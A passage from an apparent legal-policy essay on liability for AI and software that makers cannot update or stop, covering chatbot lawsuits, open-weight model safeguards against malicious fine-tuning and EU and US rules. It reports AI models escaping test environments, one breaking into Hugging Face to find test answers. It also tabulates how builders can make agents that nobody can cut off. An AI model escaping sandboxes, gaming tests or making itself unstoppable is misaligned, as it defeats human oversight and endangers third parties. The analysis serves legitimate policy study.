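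*Ortiz v. Daimler Trucks* offers some support. After a crash between a heavy truck and a passenger vehicle, the plaintiffs sued Daimler for not fitting the truck with optional collision-avoidance technology. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) reports that the court let them take their claims of defective and negligent design to a jury. Plaintiffs can therefore challenge a product for lacking an available safety feature even if everything in it works. The comparison is imperfect, because an update channel, unlike a collision-avoidance system, helps only if somebody later writes and sends a correction.

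The smoke alarm example shows how a jury might weigh the question. The figures below are invented. They compare a network-connected alarm with a battery alarm that has no connection, based on 100,000 alarms that each last ten years.

| Over ten years | Connected alarm | Battery alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault that testing before sale would miss | 20% | 1% |
| Harm if nobody corrects it | $15 million | $15 million |
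| Expected harm without updates | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Harm avoided if updates reach 80% of alarms in time | $2.4 million | $120,000 |
| Expected harm from a bad or malicious update | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of building and running the update channel | $1 million | $1 million |

For the connected alarm, updates would prevent $2.4 million of expected harm and cause $400,000, a net reduction of $2 million for a cost of $1 million. Leaving them out therefore looks unreasonable and is likely a defect. For the battery alarm, adding a connection would cause more harm than it prevented, even before counting the cost, so leaving updates out is sensible. A real jury would not have such precise figures, but it would have to consider the same factors, including the danger of the update channel itself, which can be large, as the thefts carried out through upgradeable smart contracts show.

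The maker of the connected alarm could reply that it had made the alarm safe in another way, for instance by putting the smoke sensor on a separate chip that kept working when the network software froze. If it hadn't, the family could cite the separate chip as another alternative design, perhaps a better one, since it would have worked even if the company had gone out of business.

The family also has to prove that the lack of updates caused its injuries. If rival companies discovered the router problem in 2029 and corrected their own alarms within weeks, the family can argue that this maker would have done the same by 2030. If the January fire was the first sign of the problem, an update channel would not have helped, because nobody would have known what to correct. The family might still win by showing that the original code was defective.

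The maker has a cleverer argument about causation. American courts rarely require manufacturers to send updates, so it could say that even if it had built an update channel, it would have been free not to use it. But causation depends on what would probably have happened, which can differ from what the law would have required. A company that paid to build an update channel would have little reason to leave its customers with smoke alarms that don't work. The argument would be more persuasive if the maker had a record of abandoning its updatable products soon after sale.

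Proving such a claim will be expensive. In January 2026, Tesla won a case in New York over a touchscreen that had allegedly malfunctioned and caused a crash, because the driver offered no expert testimony. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judge considered such testimony necessary for claims about complex software and vehicle controls. A family suing over missing updates would need an expert to explain how the update channel would have worked, what it would have cost and whether a correction would have arrived before the fire.

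A maker that sells an updatable alarm and later destroys its signing keys is harder to hold liable on this argument, because the alarm could be updated when it was sold. The injured family would need to argue something else, perhaps that destroying the keys was itself careless, or that years of sending updates amounted to the "assumption of a duty" that the Michigan judges mentioned in *Gregory*. Section 10 could also require the maker to warn owners that a known danger would now go unfixed.

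### Whether an AI system is a product

These rules on defective products apply only if the thing that caused harm is a product. Companies often argue that software is a service, or that a chatbot's words are speech. The leading American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Seltzer III, died by suicide following long involvement with characters on the Character.AI app. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company.

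In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She separated the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She had also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims arose from design choices like these. She was also not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

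Florida negligence law recognises a duty when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. Conway found that Character Technologies had plausibly created such a risk by releasing the app to the public and was in a position to control it. A developer that could no longer change its chatbot might argue that it lacked this control. The obvious answer is that it controlled the risk when it decided what to release. Conway did not have to decide whether control at release was enough, because Character Technologies also had control afterwards.

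The ruling came before trial, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places it in a wider trend in which courts first examined the design of social media platforms and then extended the approach to AI. But *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

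Later proceedings have not settled the question. In the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of suits against OpenAI in February. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that there were twelve suits, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thinking. Despite the title of the proceedings, the coordination order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause another wrongful-death suit, but he was deciding whether parallel state cases would resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

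In autumn 2026, OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company made this argument to a federal court in Florida, in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Eight state attorneys general filed new suits against OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

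Even if courts classify ChatGPT as a product, strict liability may not apply. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. A developer that gave up control would be less exposed to claims about its monitoring, but just as exposed to claims about its testing and its decision to release.

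### What Congress has proposed

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products. Its design test closely follows section 2 of the Restatement. The injured person would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was available "at the time of sale or distribution", unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. "Design" would include a system's unexpected skills or behaviours, so a developer could not easily avoid responsibility for what its model had learned. The bill would also make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, however careful they had been.

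But the bill contains no express duty to warn, update or recall after release. Its rule on warnings covers only risks that the developer knew of, or should have foreseen, when the product "left the developer's control". For a model that people download, that is presumably the day of release. The date is much less clear for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, which may never leave its control. A court could then hold the operator of a hosted chatbot responsible for failing to warn about recently discovered dangers, while the developer of a downloadable model would be responsible only for dangers it knew of or should have foreseen at release. State law might narrow this gap, because the bill would let states keep stronger protections.

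The bill would also apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm or the conduct that caused it came earlier. A company with a hosted system could respond by making the system safer before it hurt anyone else, but a developer that had already released an unmodifiable system could do little except warn people.

Another bill in the U.S. Senate, the RISE Act, would protect developers from some claims over errors that their AI products make when professionals use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documentation of each product's limitations and keep it current. Under the section headed "Duty to update", a developer that failed to do this would lose its immunity but would not automatically be liable. The developer of an unmodifiable model could still meet this requirement, because it could document newly discovered faults even though it couldn't correct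 them.

The AI LEAD Act was introduced on 29 September 2025 and went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still lists it only as introduced. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

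## AI models and agents that their makers cannot change

The developer of an open-weight model can't correct the copies that other people hold. But anyone with a copy can alter it, unlike the Tornado Cash pools, which no one can change. When a copy causes harm, several people may therefore have contributed to it.

### What a developer loses and what it has already decided

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that worries its chatbot might encourage vulnerable people to kill themselves. Before release, the developer can measure how often this happens and train the model to do it less. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can also watch for dangerous conversations, suspend accounts, direct users to mental health services and retrain the model when it finds a new flaw. If it publishes the weights,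 it cannot take these later steps for copies that other people run.

Warnings and corrected versions still help people who want a safer model, but not the victims of someone who prefers the unsafe one.

A developer chooses the training data, tests, safeguards and form of release before it publishes the weights. The tests are harder to design for an open-weight model, because the developer must consider what other people could turn it into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment must examine the harm a model could do after malicious retraining. Few developers had reported such tests when Casper and colleagues published their survey of open-weight safety in March 2026. OpenAI was the only developer of a leading open-weight model they knew to have done so, for gpt-oss. People routinely strip safeguards from published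 models, so a developer that tests only the original version will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the altered one.

The developer also chooses how abruptly to give up control. It can first offer the model to a small group, or to everyone through its own servers, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use it. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of the model on the developer's server while the rest runs on the user's machine. This slows the model down because the two parts must communicate constantly, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. The developer could also encrypt the whole model, but current methods only work for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than leading models have. A trial period on the developer's servers is much simpler, and an injured person's lawyer could ask why a developer had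 skipped it.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

A developer could keep some influence over other people's copies of its model if the safeguards were hard to remove. People usually remove them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly.

According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo the standard safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers who develop new defences often report that these withstand thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack them, the best withstand only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

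Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because the model never learns what the developer would otherwise have to suppress. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing the filtering in earlier work by O'Brien and colleagues took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text). For the new study, researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein data without viral proteins. The filtering made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models.

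Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as using abusive language. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies later. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them after researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends combining filtering with other defences, and adds that researchers still don't know which training material produces which abilities.

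Another approach is to practise against the attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method called PATCHER:

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. Subtracting the original weights, θ, from the attacked weights gives the change that the attack made, δ.
3. The developer trains the original to answer safely both as it is and with δ added. In symbols, it minimises α·L(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L(θ), where L measures the model's error on safe answers and α sets the balance between the two goals.
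4. After using the same δ for a number of steps, which saves computing power, the developer simulates a new attack.

The researchers then attacked the finished models and measured how often they gave harmful answers on a standard test. After fine-tuning on one set of harmful examples, the rate was 18.2% with PATCHER, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary training. With another set, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%, so the defence made little difference. An earlier defence designed for the same kind of attack did worse than ordinary training on both sets. The main experiments used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

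Better safeguards would probably raise the legal standard of care for makers, because a precaution that was once a research project can become part of reasonable care. Once a method is known to work, a developer that leaves it out needs to justify the omission. The filtering by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, although it also removed many harmless documents.

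A developer that did use it would have a stronger defense against a legal claim. If removing a safeguard took months of expert work, it would be fair to blame most of the resulting harm on whoever removed it, but that argument is weak if the work takes an afternoon. The developer could not guarantee that the safeguard would hold in either case, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. A legal duty to guarantee it would therefore in practice ban publishing weights.

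Durable safeguards would also make the model harder for well-meaning people to repair. A vaccine laboratory might need knowledge of viruses that the developer had filtered out, and might not be able to restore it easily. The more firmly a maker fixes a model's behaviour, the less the maker can say that people running copies of the model were free to change that behaviour.

### Should open release bring legal protection?

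Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that making an AI system unmodifiable should not shift responsibility away from its creators. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he traces the idea that free AI models deserve immunity to an old rule that protected charities from being sued for carelessness. American courts have abandoned that rule. A charity that gives people something useful still has to take reasonable care, and Choi sees no reason to treat a free model differently.

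Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025) compares ordinary open-source software to donated food and blood, which are valuable but can make people ill. American statutes make food donors liable only for gross carelessness or bad faith, depending on how one reads them. Blood banks generally must take reasonable care, though states differ on whether to judge them by ordinary or professional standards. Choi thinks blood is the closer comparison for software, partly because skilled contributors are scarce and partly because the law focuses mainly on the organisations that collect and pass on the donations.

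Those organisations correspond to the websites that host code. Choi would require these websites to take precautions such as checking contributors' identities, scanning for known weaknesses and flagging abandoned projects. For AI models, this would give some responsibility to sites such as Hugging Face, which can still remove a model from its own pages after the developer has lost control of the copies. This would be difficult, since Casper and colleagues report that such sites already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Choi would protect researchers who share code for academic purposes, for instance on separate platforms not meant for commercial use.

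One objection is that unpaid volunteers will stop contributing if someone can sue them. Choi replies that open-source software already has too many poor contributions and that some liability would discourage careless amateurs. The objection is weaker for leading AI models, because many of their makers are large companies such as Alibaba, Google and Meta. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) similarly argues that open models should be held to the same legal standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. Atkinson had been a lawyer for Ai2, a non-profit that publishes open models.

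Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion through American law. Product liability covers the sale or commercial distribution of a product. Suppose a developer publishes a model without adequate testing, a teenager downloads it, and the model persuades the teenager to self-harm. If the developer had no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply. If it gave the model away to increase demand for something else it sells, product liability arguably does. Negligence applies either way, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds, because the developer failed to take reasonable care before release, and its lack of control afterwards doesn't excuse that failure.

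Ramakrishnan doesn't think developers should be liable for every misuse of their models. A model that teaches programming well will teach some future thieves, and one that speeds up email will help people who send malicious software. If developers were strictly liable for all this, they might withhold useful abilities, because they would bear the full cost of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. If a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, he thinks the university may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but the original developer shouldn't be unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. But he calls the view that developers should never be held responsible for foreseeable misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

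Under his approach, whether a release was careless can depend on when it happened. Publishing the first model able to attack power grids would need an extraordinary justification. If many such models were already available, releasing another might add little danger and help defenders find weaknesses. The developer would have the same lack of control in both cases, so control can't explain the difference.

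### Buytaert's case for dividing responsibility

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, supports open weights. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he argues that publishing weights divides control among several people instead of abolishing it, and that each should answer for the decisions they controlled:

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing, documentation and the decision to release |
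| Hosting site | Security checks, access restrictions and information about a model's origin |
| Product builder | The data and tools a system can use, and which actions need human approval |
| User | Deliberate misuse |

Buytaert counts training and release as forms of control, so he holds the developer responsible for them. Despite its title, his essay therefore doesn't support the argument that a developer without control has no responsibility. He disagrees with people who treat the release as the only decision that matters. A model may write a command to delete a database, for example, but whoever built the system around it decided whether that command could run without approval.

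He compares this to Drupal, which is not to blame when someone uses its code for a fraudulent website. But when someone reports a security weakness, the project prepares a fix in private, publishes it and tells site owners to upgrade. This works because site owners want to be safe. Someone using a model to commit fraud will ignore the upgrade, so fixes released later protect people from security flaws in Drupal better than they protect people from misuse of a model.

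Dividing responsibility by control also becomes difficult when the product builder and the user are the same anonymous person. The developer may then be the only party a victim can find, as the company behind Uniswap was for the buyers of worthless tokens. A court can use Buytaert's principle to decide what the developer should answer for, but the principle doesn't ensure that anyone will compensate the victim for the rest of the harm.

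### Whether governments should restrict or review open models

In July 2026 this became a political dispute. American officials were considering measures against Chinese open-weight models after accusing Moonshot AI of copying the abilities of an Anthropic model. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that 77 had signed within days, among them OpenAI and Google. More than 230 had signed by the time Buytaert wrote.

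The signatories argued that open models increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and give defenders the same tools that attackers have. ComplexDiscovery points out that many of them had a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Meta publishes weights. They also had a good example that week of an open model helping defenders. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which said it used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence.

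Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that models without dangerous abilities are "a public good", but that developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter and his reply are partly compatible, because a government can require tests without banning open release. Neither position settles who should pay when a published model hurts someone. A company could oppose every restriction on release and still accept that careless releases should lead to liability.

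Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he expected that one eventually would.

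An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), published that August, objected that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently left out open models. He gave the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thought it made no sense to exempt that version from review because its weights would be public.

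Critics of such reviews say they are pointless for open models, because people can remove the tested safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models. That is true, but the operator of a closed model can notice and cut off those who do. Reviews are still useful for open models because they can test a model with its safeguards removed and measure the danger directly. They are also more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can later fix a problem that reviewers missed in a closed model, but can't stop a dangerous open model from spreading once its weights are published.

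MacCarthy would ban models that fail. He concedes that people abroad could still get them, but argues that a ban would apply to American hosting sites and cloud companies and make the models much less convenient to use. The ban would work like the sanctions on Tornado Cash, by restricting the services around software that nobody can recall.

### Who answers for an altered model in Europe

Article 2(2) of the EU's Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, including some open models. The aim, according to Recital 14, which Choi quotes, is "not to hamper innovation or research". The exemption doesn't depend on control, so a volunteer who could still update every copy would be exempt, while a company that had lost all control over a commercial product would not.

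Publishing a model's weights is not enough to qualify for the exemption. The recital describes free and open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, and some open-weight licences don't allow this. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain high-revenue businesses to make a separate agreement before reselling access to the model. The supply must also be non-commercial. The Directive applies if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for most purposes, but it is less clear whether it applies when a company gives a model away to attract customers to its other services. A business that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software, and the volunteer who wrote it is not.

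Under Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product-safety rules treat it as such. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and either create a new hazard or increase the risk.

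Suppose a company commercially publishes a model for steering vehicles in warehouses. A robotics firm retrains it to drive delivery robots on pavements, and one of them hits a pedestrian at dusk. If the original company had never considered outdoor use, the robotics firm has probably made a substantial modification and is liable as a manufacturer. If the retraining caused the fault, the original company can use the later-defect defence. If the model had always failed to recognise people in poor light, both companies may be liable, and the pedestrian can claim the full amount from either.

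The firm has a defence if the defect is in a part of the product that it did not modify. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new wheels, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so it may be impossible to identify an unmodified part. The firm could instead run the original model on the robot's camera footage. If the original also missed the pedestrian, the fault was probably there from the start. Anyone can run this test if the weights are public, but a victim of a hosted model rarely can. The test depends on knowing which model the robot used. Casper and colleagues describe methods for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights and for marking models so that others can recognise them, though it is still difficult to make marks that are both hard to detect and hard to remove.

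### How much alteration makes a new maker

The EU's AI Act needs a similar rule, although it regulates AI developers and does not determine who compensates victims. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

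The Commission's threshold is easy to measure but misses much of the danger. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, the 305 million tokens needed to undo the filtering in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues would take about 0.03% of the original computing power, assuming each token takes as much in fine-tuning as in the original training. That is roughly a thousandth of the threshold, so a person could remove one of the most durable safeguards available while staying far below it.

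Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), propose a test that combines a threshold for computing power with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risk. They would use it for both EU laws, so anyone who became a new provider under the AI Act would also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. A modification that used little computing power but removed a safeguard could then count as substantial. The disadvantage is that people would have to judge the consequences of their changes, which is harder than adding up computing power, particularly for a small firm that did not train the original model.

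*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers whether regulators should focus on the original developers of AI models or on the people who modify them. The original developers are fewer and richer than the modifiers, who are spread around the world and often know little about the underlying model, but they can't predict every modification. The paper recommends requiring original developers to reduce the risks from later changes, and adding rules for modifiers only where they can still raise the danger to an unacceptable level.

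A formal rule about who counts as a maker may achieve little against people who deliberately remove safeguards, because they are often anonymous or abroad. It matters more for businesses like the robotics firm, which have an address, customers and insurance. Ramakrishnan warns against spreading liability too widely among the people who pass a model on. If product liability covered non-commercial releases, a hobbyist who put somebody else's defective model into a free app might be liable for faults they did not create and could not have found.

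### California's attempt to separate shutdown from care

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. A developer that had published its model's weights would therefore not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers, which would have been impossible.

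The duty of care was wider. Choi (2024) emphasised in *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders* that developers had to take reasonable care not to produce a model "or covered model derivative" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A derivative could be an unmodified copy or a version that somebody else had fine-tuned. A developer that lost control of a copy would therefore no longer have had to shut it down, but would still have been responsible for having created the risk.

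The bill would also have shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, by treating them as the developer of a new model. That is 30% of the threshold for an original model, close to the European figure of a third. Under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller modification does not create a new provider, but SB 1047 would have expressly made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care against the risks of such a modification. This would have given developers a strong reason to test how easily others could remove their safeguards.

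Supporters of open models feared that the duty would discourage publication, because a developer could not know what thousands of strangers would do with a model. The word "reasonable" would have limited the duty, since a developer would not have been liable merely because someone had misused its model. But a company deciding whether to publish would have had to guess how a court would interpret that word. In vetoing the bill, Newsom instead objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

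### Agents that nobody can stop

In all these cases, somebody can switch off each copy of the model. AI agents act on their own using tools and accounts, and some developers are trying to build agents that no person can override.

Some AI agents combine a language model with the kind of technology behind Tornado Cash. The agent's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The program creates the passwords and digital keys for its accounts inside this area, so no human sees them. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, which lets outsiders check that the developer has not kept secret access. The agent can then hold money, post on social media and pay for its own computing.

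Whether anyone can stop such an agent depends on what else it needs:

| What the agent needs | Who could cut it off | How a builder can prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | The company hosting the model | Use an open-weight model |
| A computer | The owner of the machine, by turning it off | Run copies on machines with different owners |
| Money and accounts | Anyone who holds the keys, or the company providing the account | Create the keys inside the sealed area and hold cryptocurrency |
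| Its instructions | Anyone with the right to update them | Lock the program |

Most agents that people call unstoppable still depend on something that other people control. A sealed chip keeps a machine's owner from tampering with the agent, but the owner can still unplug the machine. A social media company can close the agent's account. A company that hosts a model can refuse to serve an agent that is causing harm, which is one of the most useful ways to stop it. Open-weight models remove that option, because nobody can withdraw a copy that the agent runs for itself.

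Botao Amber Hu, Yuhan Liu and Helena Rong interviewed experts, founders and developers in this field for *Trustless Autonomy* (2025). The appeal of these agents is that users don't need to trust an operator who might secretly change the agent or take its money. But the study points out that the technology can guarantee that nobody has interfered with the agent, but not that it will act sensibly, because language models still make things up and misunderstand instructions. Anyone can read beforehand the rules that a locked smart contract will follow, whereas people can verify which model a locked agent is running and still not know what it will do.

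Incidents in 2026 made this more worrying. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown security weakness and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3, whose weights are public, also escaped from a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. OpenAI could turn its models off because it was running them itself. If an agent built on a published model broke into other systems from sealed hardware on several continents, investigators might have to persuade each machine's owner separately to turn it off.

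The builder of such an agent would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody could control it. Pertsev's judges held that developers who want to be able to act against abuse should build in a way to do so, and that reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that chooses its own actions. American product liability might not apply, because the builder may never have sold or distributed the agent to anyone. In a similar example from Ramakrishnan, a company runs a sales agent on public message boards, and the agent encourages a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother. Because the company never sold the agent, the brother has no product liability claim, but he can sue for negligence if the risk was foreseeable.

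Ramakrishnan also proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. This would matter a great deal to victims of unstoppable agents, who would otherwise have to find out what went wrong inside a system that even its builder can't inspect.

The agent may have plenty of money, but a court can't make it pay, because it isn't a legal person that a victim can sue and no human holds the keys to its wallet. The builder could have kept part of the money in an account that a court could reach, limited how much the agent could spend, or programmed it to shut down after a year unless independent trustees renewed it. None of these measures would let the builder secretly rewrite the agent or steal from it, so they would preserve much of what users value. Users' distrust of operators is therefore not enough to justify leaving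 out all of them.

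## Laws that require software to stay changeable or stoppable

Some laws allow people to sell or register certain kinds of software only if somebody can still stop or change it. They set this condition in advance, rather than deciding what a creator owes after giving up control. The four examples in this section give this power to different people, and none covers all software.

| Law | What must be possible | Who holds the power | If the software can't do it |
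|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act, Article 36 | Stopping a smart contract that carries out a data-sharing agreement | The parties to the agreement, acting together | The vendor can't truthfully certify it |
| Wyoming and Tennessee organisation laws | Upgrading a DAO's smart contracts | Whoever the DAO's rules name, often its token holders | The DAO can't register |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Correcting security weaknesses through updates | The manufacturer | The manufacturer can't sell it in the EU |
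| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Stopping a high-risk AI system | The organisation that uses the system | The provider can't sell it in the EU |

### Smart contracts for sharing data

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives people and businesses rights over the data that their connected products generate. For example, a farmer might sell a seed company the readings from a tractor's soil sensors, using a smart contract that releases each day's readings when the payment arrives. If a fault made the contract release the farmer's financial records as well, both sides would want it to stop at once, but without a stop function it would keep running.

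Article 36 of the EU Data Act requires smart contracts to allow "safe termination and interruption". According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, they must have a mechanism "to terminate the continued execution of transactions" and include functions that can reset or stop the contract. The duty falls on the vendor of an application that uses smart contracts or, if there is no vendor, on anyone who deploys them for others as a business. Companies that write them only for internal use are exempt. The rule has applied since 12 September 2025.

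According to Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act for smart contract*, vendors assess their own compliance and make a formal declaration of conformity, which national authorities can check. A vendor whose smart contract nobody can stop can't truthfully make that declaration. The vendor would have to use a different contract, even if a stranger wrote and locked the original years ago, because the duty belongs to whoever sells the application. An authority could penalise the vendor but couldn't stop the old contract.

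Blockchain developers object to what they call a "kill switch". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they complain that a power to suspend a contract, or special access for one party, could undermine the immutability and decentralisation that people use blockchains for. In November 2025 the European Commission largely accepted this objection and proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission also argued that terms such as "robustness" lacked clear definitions and that the rule could discourage new kinds of business.

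A contract's permanent code can include a stop function, and developers already use standard tools to write one, so the claim that a stop function is incompatible with an immutable ledger goes too far. Article 36 rules out contracts that nobody can stop, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to rewrite them. The vendor doesn't need the power to stop the contract alone, either. Under Recital 104 of the Act, which DATUREX reprints, termination implies the mutual consent of the parties, so the contract could require signatures from both the farmer and the seed company. That would prevent a dishonest vendor from stopping the contract, but it would fail if the seed company was causing the problem and refused to sign.

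The complaint about vague terms is stronger, because a developer has to declare that a contract has "a very high degree of robustness" without any agreed standard to measure it against. That is a reason to write the standard, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping the requirement for a stop function.

The EU's governments appear to favour deleting Article 36. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, contains the line "Article 36 is deleted". A revision in June changed the data rules only on trade secrets. The governments agreed their position for negotiations with Parliament on 21 October.

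Parliament is less settled. In the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), Brando Benifei opposes deleting Article 36 because that would remove minimum safeguards that keep these contracts secure and controllable, though he accepts that the legal uncertainty needs fixing. His committee only advises the two committees in charge, whose members presented their own first draft on 13 July. Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that they would negotiate amendments after the summer. Article 36 remains law unless Parliament and the governments agree to remove it.

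### Organisations that must be able to upgrade their code

Wyoming has let DAOs register as a type of limited liability company since 2021, and Tennessee has done so since 2022. Registration gives a DAO legal recognition and normally means its members don't have to pay its debts themselves. In return, both states require the DAO's smart contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment", as the lawyers Daniel Davis and Alexander Kim put it in Bloomberg Law.

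Running locked contracts is not an offence, but a DAO that does so can't register under these laws, and a regulator may then treat its members as an unincorporated association, as happened with Ooki DAO. This reverses the argument from lost control, because members are protected from liability only if they keep the power to change the software. The condition makes some sense from a state's point of view, because a court order against a registered company is of little use if the company can't change the program that runs its business.

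Davis and Kim point out that this condition conflicts with the incentive *Van Loon* created to lock contracts. A DAO that makes its contracts upgradeable to register may bring them back within the Treasury's sanctions power. They think this matters most for privacy services and cross-border payment software.

Treasury can't block a contract merely because somebody can upgrade it. The law also requires a foreign interest in the property, which narrows the conflict. A DAO that lends money to American farmers therefore faces little risk. Being able to upgrade may even help a DAO stay off the sanctions list, since it could shut out a sanctioned user.

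The developers of a mixer face a harder choice between registering a DAO to protect its members and locking the code to protect it from sanctions. They might try to do both by registering a DAO that controls only the changeable parts, much as Tornado Cash's token holders could vote on optional features but not on the pools. Whether this would work depends on which contracts count as the DAO's own. If nearly all of the DAO's income came from a locked pool, it would struggle to argue that the pool wasn't its own.

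### Security updates for connected products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers far more software, applying to almost any commercial hardware or software that connects to another device or a network. Its first recital lists as problems widespread security weaknesses and the "insufficient and inconsistent provision of security updates to address them".

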